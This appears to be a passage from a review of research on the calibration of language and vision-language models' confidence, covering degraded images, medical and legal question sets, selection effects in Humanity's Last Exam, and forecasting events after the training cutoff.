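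Deliberate changes to an image can do more harm than accidental damage. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, found that small alterations could give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones without changing a word of any answer. They tested four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, whose confidence had a median AUROC between 0.72 and 0.83 on the original images. A system that relies on confidence could therefore begin to accept wrong answers, and someone monitoring only the answers would not notice the change.

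### Why temperature scaling failed in the dark

Ferdous also fitted a temperature on undamaged photos and applied it to the damaged ones. On the undamaged photos, Qwen2-VL was right 99% of the time, but its stated confidence was only about 90%. The best temperature was therefore 0.5, which raises any confidence that is already above 50%.

A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds of a single stated confidence, so a confidence of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 81 to 1, or 98.8%. This correction cut ECE on undamaged photos from 9.0% to 0.2%. In severe darkness, where accuracy was 22%, it raised a confidence of 87% to about 98% and increased ECE from 65.0% to 75.6%.

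Ferdous explains that rescaling a nearly constant number cannot add information to it. But the correction also went in the wrong direction, because the model was underconfident on the photos used for fitting and badly overconfident on dark ones. The model's stated confidence was about 90% on clear photos and 87% on very dark ones, so no correction based on that number alone could have adjusted the two very differently. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model answers.

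### Replacing or removing the image

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, replaced each image with a detailed written description. In a further test, an image generator turned the description back into a picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered the same 4,500 questions each time.

| What the model received with the question | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 88.3% | 8.8% |
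| Written description | 72.3% | 25.4% |
| Image generated from the description | 84.4% | 14.9% |

With the description instead of the image, accuracy fell by 16.0 percentage points and ECE rose by almost the same amount, 16.6 points. The change in ECE looks much worse as a ratio because ECE nearly tripled. If all the error was overconfidence, average confidence was 97% with the image and 98% with the description, so the model did not become less confident when its accuracy fell.

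More surprisingly, images generated from descriptions restored three quarters of the lost accuracy. These images can't contain any evidence about the originals beyond what is in the descriptions, apart from details that the generator happens to guess correctly. LLaVA must therefore have been worse at using the same information in written form, so missing information can't explain the whole loss.

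LLaVA's calibration suffered more than its accuracy when Kim and colleagues gave it text questions from MMLU and ARC. They compared it with Vicuna, the language model it was built from. Vicuna answered 53.9% of the questions correctly, with an ECE of 20.1%, while LLaVA answered 39.8% correctly, with an ECE of 42.0%. Accuracy was 14 points lower and ECE 22 points higher, so learning to handle images had apparently made LLaVA more confident on text as well as less accurate. The difference could be due to the absence of an image or to lasting effects of the extra training. Adding a generated picture to each question reduced ECE only slightly, to 39.5%, which suggests the training is the more likely cause.

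The proposed remedy, the Latent Imagination Module, is a small network that reads the question and produces the kind of internal signal LLaVA would normally receive from an image. It reduced ECE from 42.0% to 3.7% and raised accuracy to 62.2%. That accuracy is well above that of Vicuna, which never needed images, so much of the gain probably came from training the module on 2,000 questions of the same kind with their correct answers. The module also reduced overconfidence on eight text-only question sets that were not used in training, which is better evidence that the benefit carries over.

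### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

When a model is asked how much taller one bar in a chart is than another, it can misread a bar or subtract wrongly. A sharper image might prevent the misreading but not the subtraction error. The user can't tell from a single confidence score which error is more likely, and a model with high confidence in its arithmetic may report high confidence in an answer based on misread numbers.

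Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train a model to describe the image and rate its confidence in what it saw, then to reason and rate its confidence in the reasoning. They combine the two numbers, v and r, with the harmonic mean:

overall confidence = 2 × v × r ÷ (v + r)

If v is 0.2 and r is 0.9, the result is 0.33, compared with 0.55 for an ordinary average, so one weak step pulls the total down. If r is the chance of reasoning correctly from a correct view of the image, the chance that both steps succeed is v × r, or 0.18, so the formula is not quite a rule of probability. Training has to correct for the difference by adjusting the numbers the model reports.

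The researchers had no labels for whether the model's descriptions were right, so they instead hid 80% of the image and measured how much the probabilities of the words in the description changed. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image. They combined the size of this change with the model's uncertainty about each word, and rewarded the model when its visual confidence matched the resulting score. Its overall confidence had to match the correctness of the answer, as in the reinforcement learning methods described earlier.

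On 13 sets of visual problems, training Qwen3-VL-4B to give two confidences, with a visual score as an extra training signal, lowered its average ECE from 42.1% to 9.8% and raised its AUROC from 0.524 to 0.763. RLCR, a similar method with only one confidence, reached an ECE of 16.7% and an AUROC of 0.694. Asking for two confidences without the visual score gave almost the same results as RLCR, so the benefit came from the visual score and not from splitting the confidence in two.

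Xiao and colleagues then removed the images from DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, which made the questions unanswerable.

| Model | Average confidence with the image | Average confidence without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 92.6% | 69.8% |
| RLCR | 93.7% | 53.2% |
| VL-Calibration | 83.4% | 21.8% |

This is strong evidence that VL-Calibration detects when an image is missing, but it is less clear whether it detects that it has misread one. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, kept the image and question but replaced the model's own description with a different one. The 4-billion-parameter VL-Calibration model gave nearly the same distribution of confidence in 82% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% for the original model. When they hid everything the VL-Calibration model had written, its confidence rose slightly on average.

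The two results are compatible. VL-Calibration may estimate its chance of success from the image and question, without checking its response. It would then report low confidence for a missing image or a hard problem, but not for a mistake on an easy one. Xiao and colleagues did find lower visual confidence on responses that people had labelled as visually wrong, but this could also be because those images were harder.

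Models can also write fluently about an image without using it much. *Look Before You Commit* (2026) tested models that fill in the words of an answer out of order, and found that nearly 90% of their high-confidence word choices did not depend on access to the image. This figure overstates the problem, since some of these words would be predictable from the sentence, but confidence alone could not identify the choices that the image supported.

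### Training confidence to fall with image quality

In *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026) train models by comparing their confidence across answers and across images. A model loses reward if, over several attempts at the same question, its right answers don't have higher confidence than its wrong ones. It also loses reward if its confidence doesn't drop enough when an image is damaged, and the required drop grows with the damage.

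The table compares ranking-aware training with ordinary reinforcement learning on six multiple-choice tests. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training first. Accuracy is an average over the levels of damage.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, clean images | ECE, severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 43.8%, 54.4% | 35.4%, 30.3% | 36.4%, 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4%, 58.0% | 31.9%, 28.7% | 34.2%, 30.2% |
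| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.6%, 63.4% | 32.3%, 27.0% | 34.0%, 29.4% |

Average ECE fell by 11% to 14% in relative terms but stayed near 30%. For the first two models, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell, so more accurate answers could explain the whole improvement in ECE. Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B clearly became less overconfident for a given accuracy.

The image damage was also a weak test, because even severe damage lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by only 1.2 points after ordinary training. Either the model could still get what it needed from the images, or it was answering many questions without them. In both cases, a large drop in confidence would have been a mistake. Cui and colleagues found that training with mild damage gave better calibration than training with heavy damage at every level of damage tested.

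### Medical images

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on three sets of questions about medical images, mostly radiology. They measured confidence by the agreement among 20 sampled answers. Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 points. Asking the models to reason first or warning them about mistakes did not reliably help.

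Platt scaling cut the average ECE of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from 41.9% to 4.2% for stated confidence on open-ended questions. The fitting and test questions came from the same pool, so the result involves no distribution shift. Platt scaling also left the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged, so AUROC stayed the same.

Byun and colleagues added a second signal to rank the answers better. They sampled ten answers from the original image and ten from a slightly altered copy, and used the differences to estimate whether the model's answer was made up rather than based on the image. Combining this estimate with confidence raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 points, and by 7.3 on open-ended questions. Gains on yes-or-no questions were inconsistent. The results depended little on which of the three question sets they used for fitting, though all three cover similar material.

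### How far the results apply to the strongest models

Nearly all the models that wrote answers in these experiments are open and have between 2 and 38 billion parameters. Within that range, larger models were still overconfident. In the medical study, accuracy rose by 9 points between the 2- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, and so did confidence. But the strongest current models differ from these in training as well as size, so this trend may not hold for them.

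The only direct evidence here on leading commercial models is old. Ferdous reports that Borszukovszki and colleagues tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus in 2025 on images degraded by noise, blur and compression. All three models were overconfident, and their expected calibration error (ECE) rose as the images became more degraded. Calibration was better when models declined to answer more often, but Ferdous's multiple-choice format did not allow them to decline.

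Current models probably interpret degraded images much better, so the level of darkness at which a 2-billion-parameter model fails is weak evidence of when they would fail. The argument about temperature scaling applies to models of any size, because a correction fitted where a model is underconfident will raise its confidence. The missing-image test would be the easiest to repeat on a commercial model, since it needs only the model's stated confidence and questions that nobody can answer without the picture.

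## Surveys of confidence in medicine, law and expert science

Most of the experiments so far changed one feature of a question, such as its language or its image, and compared the model's confidence before and after. A survey instead uses unaltered questions from a professional field and compares the model's confidence with its accuracy. A hospital or law firm can use the result to judge how far to trust the model's confidence on similar questions. But a survey does not separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty, which usually rise together.

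### The hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues measured how difficulty affects calibration by asking 11 models for their confidence on six sets of questions. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, but the models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. The table gives accuracy, then confidence, for five models on logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and reading questions from a college admission test (SAT).

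| Model | LSAT logic | SAT reading |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 34%, 89% | 84%, 86% |
| GPT-4o | 36%, 86% | 93%, 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45%, 71% | 99%, 83% |
| o3 | 97%, 82% | 98%, 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97%, 98% | 99%, 93% |

GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points on the logic questions and underconfident by 14 on the reading questions. Both tests were easy for o3, and it was underconfident on both, so the direction of the error on a given test can depend on the model.

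These two tests differ in subject as well as difficulty. In LifeEval, described earlier, the task is always to guess someone's age at death, and only the required accuracy changes. When the guess had to fall within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability of being right was 9.6%, an overconfidence of about 25 points. When it had to fall within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%, an underconfidence of about 12 points. Confidence rose by only 46 points while the real probability rose by 82.

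Michael and colleagues also fitted a line that predicts overconfidence from difficulty. A slope of 1 means roughly that confidence does not change with difficulty, and a slope of 0 means that it adjusts fully. The slope averaged 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence was about the same however hard the question was.

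Some of the reasoning models' advantage could come from memory. Another language model found strong evidence in 72% of DeepSeek-R1's answers that R1 was using specific values from the official life tables. But it found such evidence in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 answers, and Sonnet's slope was still only 0.18.

Michael and colleagues say the simplest explanation for the hard-easy effect is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. This can make a model overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even when none of the questions are unfamiliar. Suppose a model's confidence always falls halfway between 70% and its true chance of being right. When that chance is 30%, its confidence is 50%, which is 20 points too high. When the chance is 90%, its confidence is 80%, which is 10 points too low.

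### Differences between medical specialties

Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models and three from OpenAI on 1,810 questions from 11 medical specialties. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured how consistent the answers were. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 in seven of the specialties.

| Specialty | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 93.9% | 0.95 |
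| Cardiology | 89.5% | 0.90 |
| Paediatrics | 89.9% | 0.84 |
| Neurology | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| Gastroenterology | 90.1% | 0.75 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 93.2% | 0.71 |
| Speech-language pathology | 31.2% | 0.50 |

Accuracy was almost the same in cardiology and gastroenterology, but consistency identified errors much better in cardiology than in gastroenterology. A hospital that checked only accuracy would miss this difference. The difference could be partly due to chance, since GPT-4.1 got only about 15 of the 145 questions wrong in each specialty.

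In speech-language pathology, consistency was no better than chance at distinguishing GPT-4.1's right answers from its wrong ones. All 13 models scored between 27% and 35% in this field, where guessing would give 25%. In clinical psychology they scored between 67% and 94%. Speech-language pathology may be unfamiliar to all of the models, but the small gap between the weakest and strongest could also mean that many answers in the answer key are wrong.

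A field's rarity is a poor predictor of its difficulty, as the results for the other rare specialties show. Testoni and Calixto chose five specialties because test sets seldom cover them. Llama 3.1 70B scored between 87% and 93% on four of them, compared with 75% to 85% on the six common specialties. The questions for the rare specialties came from mock tests and practice exams, and were probably easier.

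More accurate models did not always have better discrimination, either. In obstetrics and gynaecology, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was right only 51% of the time, yet its consistency separated right answers from wrong ones better than the larger models' did. OpenBioLLM, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on medical text, was the most accurate open model on questions about procedures but had the worst calibration and discrimination on them.

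Testoni and Calixto also built conformal prediction sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. Coverage was 93.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 90.1% for OpenBioLLM, but only 85.5% for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1's coverage ranged from 83.3% in infectious diseases to 89.7% in obstetrics and gynaecology. Its overall shortfall, measured on 870 questions, is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The validation questions used to set the threshold may therefore have differed from the test questions, even though both came from the same collection.

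### Specialist questions and looking things up

Some medical systems save time by looking up documents only when the model's confidence is low. This works if the model has low confidence on the questions it would get wrong. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with Qwen2.5-32B on 500 questions from each of three sets. It measured confidence as the gap in probability between the model's top two options.

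| Question set | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with documents | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedQA, US licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MedXpertQA, specialist questions | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Documents helped most on the specialist questions, where confidence gave no useful guide to when the model needed them. She and colleagues conclude that the confidence signal was missing, not merely miscalibrated, and their five attempts at correction reached an AUROC of 0.507 at best. (Other analyses in the paper put the AUROC of token probability on MedXpertQA between 0.39 and 0.47, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

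The model failed partly because it could answer so few of these questions. MedXpertQA has ten options per question, so guessing gets 10% right. A model that knew 5.3% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 14.8%, and nearly two thirds of its right answers would be lucky guesses. Even if its confidence perfectly separated what it knew from what it guessed, its AUROC would be only about 0.68.

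Lucky guesses explain much less about stronger models. She and colleagues asked five of these models to state their confidence on 200 questions from each set. Each table cell shows accuracy, then AUROC.

| Model | MedQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5%, 0.869 | 57.5%, 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0%, 0.842 | 45.0%, 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0%, 0.815 | 31.0%, 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0%, 0.542 | 41.0%, 0.408 |
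| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0%, 0.461 | 30.5%, 0.493 |

By the same calculation, Qwen3.7-Plus could still have reached an AUROC of about 0.96 on MedXpertQA despite guessing, far above the 0.614 it achieved. Its confidence must have failed on questions where it had real knowledge. The DeepSeek and Kimi results are weaker evidence about the move to specialist questions, because those models' confidence was already close to useless on the licensing exam. The MedQA figures are also imprecise, since each is based on 8 to 26 wrong answers.

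For a developer, the practical danger is that a test on licensing questions would have approved the confidence of Qwen, GLM and MiniMax.

### When the right answer is missing

A model's confidence should fall when information it needs is missing, as is often the case in medicine. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tried to test this with 500 medical exam questions. In one experiment they left each question intact but added a warning that details might be missing. The strongest warning lowered GPT-5's average confidence from 81% to 80% and GPT-4o's from 91% to 90%.

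The warnings that something was missing were false, and accuracy hardly changed. Steady confidence was therefore reasonable for GPT-5, which was slightly underconfident to begin with. Tahermazandarani and colleagues, however, see the steady confidence as a failure to account for uncertainty.

In their other, more informative experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that as the right choice. The last column of the table gives the share of all questions on which the model chose a wrong option with confidence above 80%.

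| Model | Original accuracy | Original confidence | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence after the change | Confident errors after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

(The study also included LLaMA-3-8B, but its published figures do not add up.)

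GPT-5 picked a wrong option more often than any other model in the table, yet made the fewest confident errors, because its confidence fell by 12 points. That drop was much too small for the 64-point fall in its accuracy. The wording of the new option, which stated that the information was insufficient, may have contributed to GPT-5's low score. The case description still contained everything needed to work out the answer, so there was some reason for a model that could work it out to reject that option.

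### A specialist model with worse calibration

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) found that a model fine-tuned on medical data was more overconfident than a general assistant on two tasks involving medical terms. If unfamiliar vocabulary caused overconfidence, the extra training should have reduced it. The study compared UltraMedical, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, with the general assistant Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. UltraMedical was slightly less accurate at choosing the definition of a term from a patient's record (74.1%, compared with 76.1%) and clearly less accurate at deciding whether a word was jargon that a layperson would not understand (53.1%, compared with 58.8%).

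UltraMedical's overconfidence on the jargon task came from mistaking ordinary terms, such as "tablet" and "addiction", for jargon. It made this error on 367 of the 368 items that it got wrong and the general model got right. The gap between its scores for the two options averaged 3.04 on those 368 items, compared with 1.64 on items that only the general model got wrong.

Keng and Sun traced this bias to a few parts of the network that already favoured the answer "jargon" in the general model and had more influence in the medical one. Reducing the weight of those parts raised UltraMedical's accuracy to 56.1%. The result shows that a model trained for a field can be worse at assessing its own answers there than a general model. It does not establish that medical training generally harms calibration, because the comparison covers one pair of small models that differ in more than their exposure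 to medicine.

### Legal citations

When an American court cites an earlier case, it often summarises the holding (what that case decided) in brackets. CaseHOLD, a standard legal test, removes the summary and asks a model to choose the right one from five. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, added the option "none of these" and, in 1,670 of the 5,314 items, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

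In a pilot on 1,000 items, Demir also asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna for its confidence. When none of the available holdings was correct, the model still chose one 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in those choices averaged 0.91. Its ECE over the whole pilot was 29%, compared with 7% and 8% for two decision models, which return a probability for each option.

The main experiment tested more language models but did not ask them for their confidence. When no holding was correct, the six models that write answers still chose one in 38% to 86% of items, and four decision models did so in 30% to 61%. A lower rate does not necessarily mean that a model is better at recognising when to refuse, because it may just refuse more often. TypeSafe's Jev, the most cautious decision model, also rejected the correct holding in 26% of the items that had one, compared with 4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most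 cautious of the models that write answers.

Unfamiliar law is probably not the main cause of these errors. Gemini chose the right holding 74% of the time from the case citation alone, without the surrounding passage, when chance was 20%. Replacing every case name and citation with an invented one lowered the ten models' accuracy by at most 5.7 points. The models had learned much of the case law and depended little on recognising it. They did badly on questions whose right answer was "none of these", as the Anthropic models had in 2022.

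Demir also found that a small model could learn better-calibrated probabilities for this task. Qwen3-8B began with an ECE of 50%, mainly because it answered "none" far too often. After fine-tuning on Jev's probabilities for 10,000 other items, its ECE was 2.5%, lower than Jev's 5.6%. The training and test items came from the same dataset, so this result is weak evidence about other legal work.

### Confident errors in consumer chatbots

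John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested the consumer versions of three chatbots used in India. They wrote 60 short contract law cases, removed identifying names, and asked each chatbot for a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. The last ten cases mostly concerned a 2018 law that made courts, which previously had wide discretion, more likely to order someone to carry out a contract.

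| Chatbot | Right, all 60 cases | Wrong with confidence 9 or 10 | Right, last ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 4 | 7 |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 46 | 9 | 6 |
| Meta AI, through WhatsApp | 41 | 19 | 5 |

Meta AI got 19 cases wrong and gave every one of those verdicts a confidence of 9 or 10. A user who checked only the less confident answers would have caught none of Meta AI's errors, three of ChatGPT's seven and five of Perplexity's 14.

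John and colleagues say that their count of confident errors measures risk and does not estimate calibration. A chatbot can make few confident errors because it is usually right or because it is seldom confident. Their prompt told the chatbots to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have made the chatbots more confident.

The weaker results on the last ten cases resemble concept shift, where the right answer to the same question changes. The new law was old enough to be in the chatbots' training text, but much more text describes the previous rule. John and colleagues suspect that the older judgments outweighed the new law, but acknowledge that their test cannot establish this. In one case, Perplexity, which searches the web before answering, gave a false notice period of seven days, when the law requires at least 30. With ten cases in each category, a difference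 of two or three right answers is weak evidence.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known survey of expert knowledge is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences and other academic fields. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released it in January 2025. At launch, the leading models answered fewer than one question in ten correctly and had calibration errors above 80%. On the leaderboard as it stood on 24 November 2026, the two top models had errors of 39% and 20%. (The exam uses a root-mean-square version of calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.)

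The exam was built mostly from proposed questions that leading models of the time got wrong. This selection makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident, so the apparent improvement may overstate progress in models' knowledge of their own limits.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 70% confidence in each answer and gets 700 right. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions. If the test's designers keep only the 300 questions it missed, its confidence is still 70% but its accuracy is zero. It now appears overconfident by 70 points, although the model has not changed.

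Suppose a later model is tested on the 300 questions the earlier model got wrong. The later model also got 700 of the original 1,000 right and gave every answer a confidence of 0.7. If its errors are independent of the earlier model's, it gets 70% of the 300 right and appears perfectly calibrated. If it shares half of the earlier model's errors, it gets 150 right and appears overconfident by 20 points. The apparent calibration error has fallen from 70 points to zero or 20, although neither accuracy nor calibration on the original questions has improved.

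Some of the fall in calibration error since launch is therefore an effect of the filter, because the creators used early models to choose the questions, which put those models at a disadvantage. Higher accuracy would reduce the error further, even if newer models were as confident as the old ones. The filter can also make a better model look worse than it is. Suppose a model answers 900 of the original 1,000 questions correctly, with 0.9 confidence on each, and 80 of its 100 errors are among the 300 questions that the filter kept. It would score 73% on those 300 and look overconfident by 17 points.

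Comparing the top two models on the leaderboard is fairer, since neither existed when the creators chose the questions. One had about twice the calibration error of the other, so a high score on the exam does not guarantee good calibration. A model that tends to repeat the early models' mistakes would still be at a disadvantage.

The filter does not prove that the early models were well calibrated either. A calibrated model that varies its confidence will usually be less confident on the questions it misses. If it gave half of the 1,000 questions a confidence of 90% and the other half 50%, it would miss 50 of the first group and 250 of the second, and its average confidence on those 300 errors would be only 57%. The launch models were much more confident than that on questions they nearly always got wrong. They could have been well calibrated only if they were equally confident, and usually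 right, on many questions that the creators threw out. To find out, researchers would have to measure confidence on all the proposed questions before removing any.

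## Tests on events after the training data end

A hard expert question may not be new to a model, because its training text could contain the answer. Questions about events after the model's training cutoff, the date on which that text ends, are much more likely to be new. How confident the model should be about these later events depends on whether a known fact has changed, an event has happened without the model's knowledge, or the outcome is still undecided.

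Suppose a model's training data ended two years ago, and someone asks it who coaches a football club. The coach named in that data may have left since, which would be an example of concept shift. If 30% of coaches leave each year, the model's confidence in that name should be only about 49% (0.7 × 0.7), even if it was 100% when the data ended.

If someone asks the same model who won last month's election, the result isn't in its training data. The model can decline to answer, as it should on some questions in the abstention test AbstentionBench, or it can make a forecast. If the information it has gives one candidate a 60% chance, then 60% is the right confidence, even though the result is public. That would also be the right confidence if the election were next month, but a web search could then only add evidence, whereas it could settle who won last month's.

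Testers can rule out a memorized answer only if the question was settled after the training cutoff. Even then, the developer's stated cutoff may be approximate, and an outcome can be nearly certain well before it is official. The safest design is to record the model's confidence before the event happens.

### Why a model can't pretend not to know

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so some researchers ask about past events and tell the model to ignore anything it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each question was settled either before all the models' training cutoffs or after all of them.

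Without an instruction to use only information from before 2023, the models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Adding the instruction closed just 48% of the gap between the two groups. The later questions were not much harder for people, whose early forecasts scored 0.232 on the first group and 0.243 on the second.

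Comparing models with different cutoffs provides another check. On questions settled in the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had training data from that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two models scored similarly on questions that were new to both.

The models' written reasoning usually showed no sign of the problem. In the reasoning models, 98.8% of explanations contained no obvious reference to later information, yet these models kept a larger advantage on the earlier questions than the other models did. The leak was sometimes obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023. It answered yes with 100% confidence and cited parliamentary votes that it was supposed to ignore.

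This makes such tests especially misleading about calibration. A model that has memorized a result can give it 99% confidence and be right, which is little evidence that its confidence would be accurate in a real forecast.

### Facts that have changed

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested whether a model's internal state contains a sign that a fact has changed since training. They wrote 3,511 questions about who headed a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year. They used six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. For each model, they trained a probe, a simple linear predictor that uses the model's internal state at the start of its answer to estimate whether the fact has changed.

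A probe could do well using only the year in the question, because only facts about years after the cutoff can have changed. The researchers therefore used only questions about those years, and tested the probe on facts it was not trained on. With these controls, its AUROC for separating changed facts from unchanged ones was 0.83 to 0.95, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 without them.

Elbadry and colleagues also gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed after one model's training cutoff but before the other's. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher probe score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. The researchers conclude that the probe score reflects each model's knowledge rather than a property of the question.

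That conclusion is too strong, because each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on the model's cutoff. A probe for a model from 2022 could learn that questions about 2023 often involve changed facts, while a probe for a model from 2024 could learn that they don't. The controlled results are better evidence, but none of the comparison methods used only the year and the type of fact to predict change, so it is unclear how much the internal state improved the predictions.

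Unlike the probe, the models' output confidence barely detected changed facts. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.52, and disagreement among ten sampled answers had 0.54. Removing the directions in the internal state that tracked correctness and uncertainty hardly affected the probe. When the researchers removed the direction associated with change from Llama 2, all 300 answers they checked stayed the same, so the model was probably not using that information.

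These AUROC figures compare changed facts with unchanged ones, and a model can be wrong about either, so confidence can still help find outdated answers. When a model named a former office-holder, it was usually less certain than when it was right. But the models were more confident in 31% of these outdated answers than in the typical right answer, and a filter that flagged answers with high uncertainty missed 55% of the outdated ones. Sampling more answers would not help much, because the models tended to repeat the same outdated name.

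### What a Brier score mixes together

Most forecasting studies report Brier scores, which depend on both calibration and knowledge. For yes-or-no events, grouping the forecasts by probability splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's forecast probability and how often its events happened, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the groups' actual rates differ from the overall rate, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate, so it is the same for every forecaster.

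Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. One forecaster gives every event a 30% chance. A second gives 10% to 50 events, of which 5 happen, and 50% to the other 50, of which 25 happen. A third gives 80% to the 30 events that happen and 20% to the 70 that don't.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every event | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10% or 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
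| 20% or 80% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The third forecaster has by far the best Brier score but is the only miscalibrated one. A model may therefore beat another on Brier score because its forecasts are more informative, even if they are no better calibrated.

### Forecasts without web search

On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the market Kalshi. All were settled in October and November 2025, after the stated training cutoffs of all five models. The answer to 60% of the questions was "no".

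| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Published ECE | Errors above 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 29.8% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 39.5% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 29.7% | 32.4% |

The published calibration errors are probably too high for most of the models. The models had to answer yes or no and then give their confidence that the answer was "yes", but some seem to have given their confidence in their own answer instead. GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions, although its other scores imply that it answered "no" about 230 times. The scoring would treat a correct "no" given with 95% confidence as a 95% forecast of "yes" and count it as a severe error.

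Comparing accuracy with average confidence in the chosen answer avoids most of this problem. By that measure, all five models were overconfident, with gaps ranging from 4.5 points for Claude to 16 for Qwen. The scoring problem also casts doubt on Nel's finding that four of the models did worse than a constant forecast of 40%, the share of questions that resolved "yes".

Claude seems to have mostly followed the instruction, so its calibration curve is easier to interpret. Its forecasts were too extreme at both ends and unevenly calibrated in between. Of the 36 events to which it gave less than 10% (5% on average), 19% happened, and of the 20 to which it gave more than 90% (95% on average), 70% happened. The 31 events it put between 30% and 40% (36% on average) and the 34 it put between 50% and 60% (57% on average) happened equally often, 35% of the time.

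Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used a much larger sample of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They gave six models only the question and compared each model's Brier score with that of a constant forecast equal to the overall rate of "yes". On the later half of the questions, the constant forecast scored 0.216. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and the newer ones did no better than the older ones. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.210 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234.

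Some of these later questions were not new to three of the four Claude models, because the set begins on 30 June 2025, before those models' listed cutoffs. Only Claude Opus 4.1, with a cutoff of March 2025, had a fully unseen set, and it had the best score. Memory probably made little difference, because the Claude models did no better on questions from 2024 and before. The two Qwen models, whose cutoff was in 2023, did worse on that earlier set than on the later one, which suggests that its questions were harder. The study doesn't compare the models with market prices, so it shows that the Claude models' forecasts were informative but not how close they came to the best available forecast.

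### Forecasts with web search

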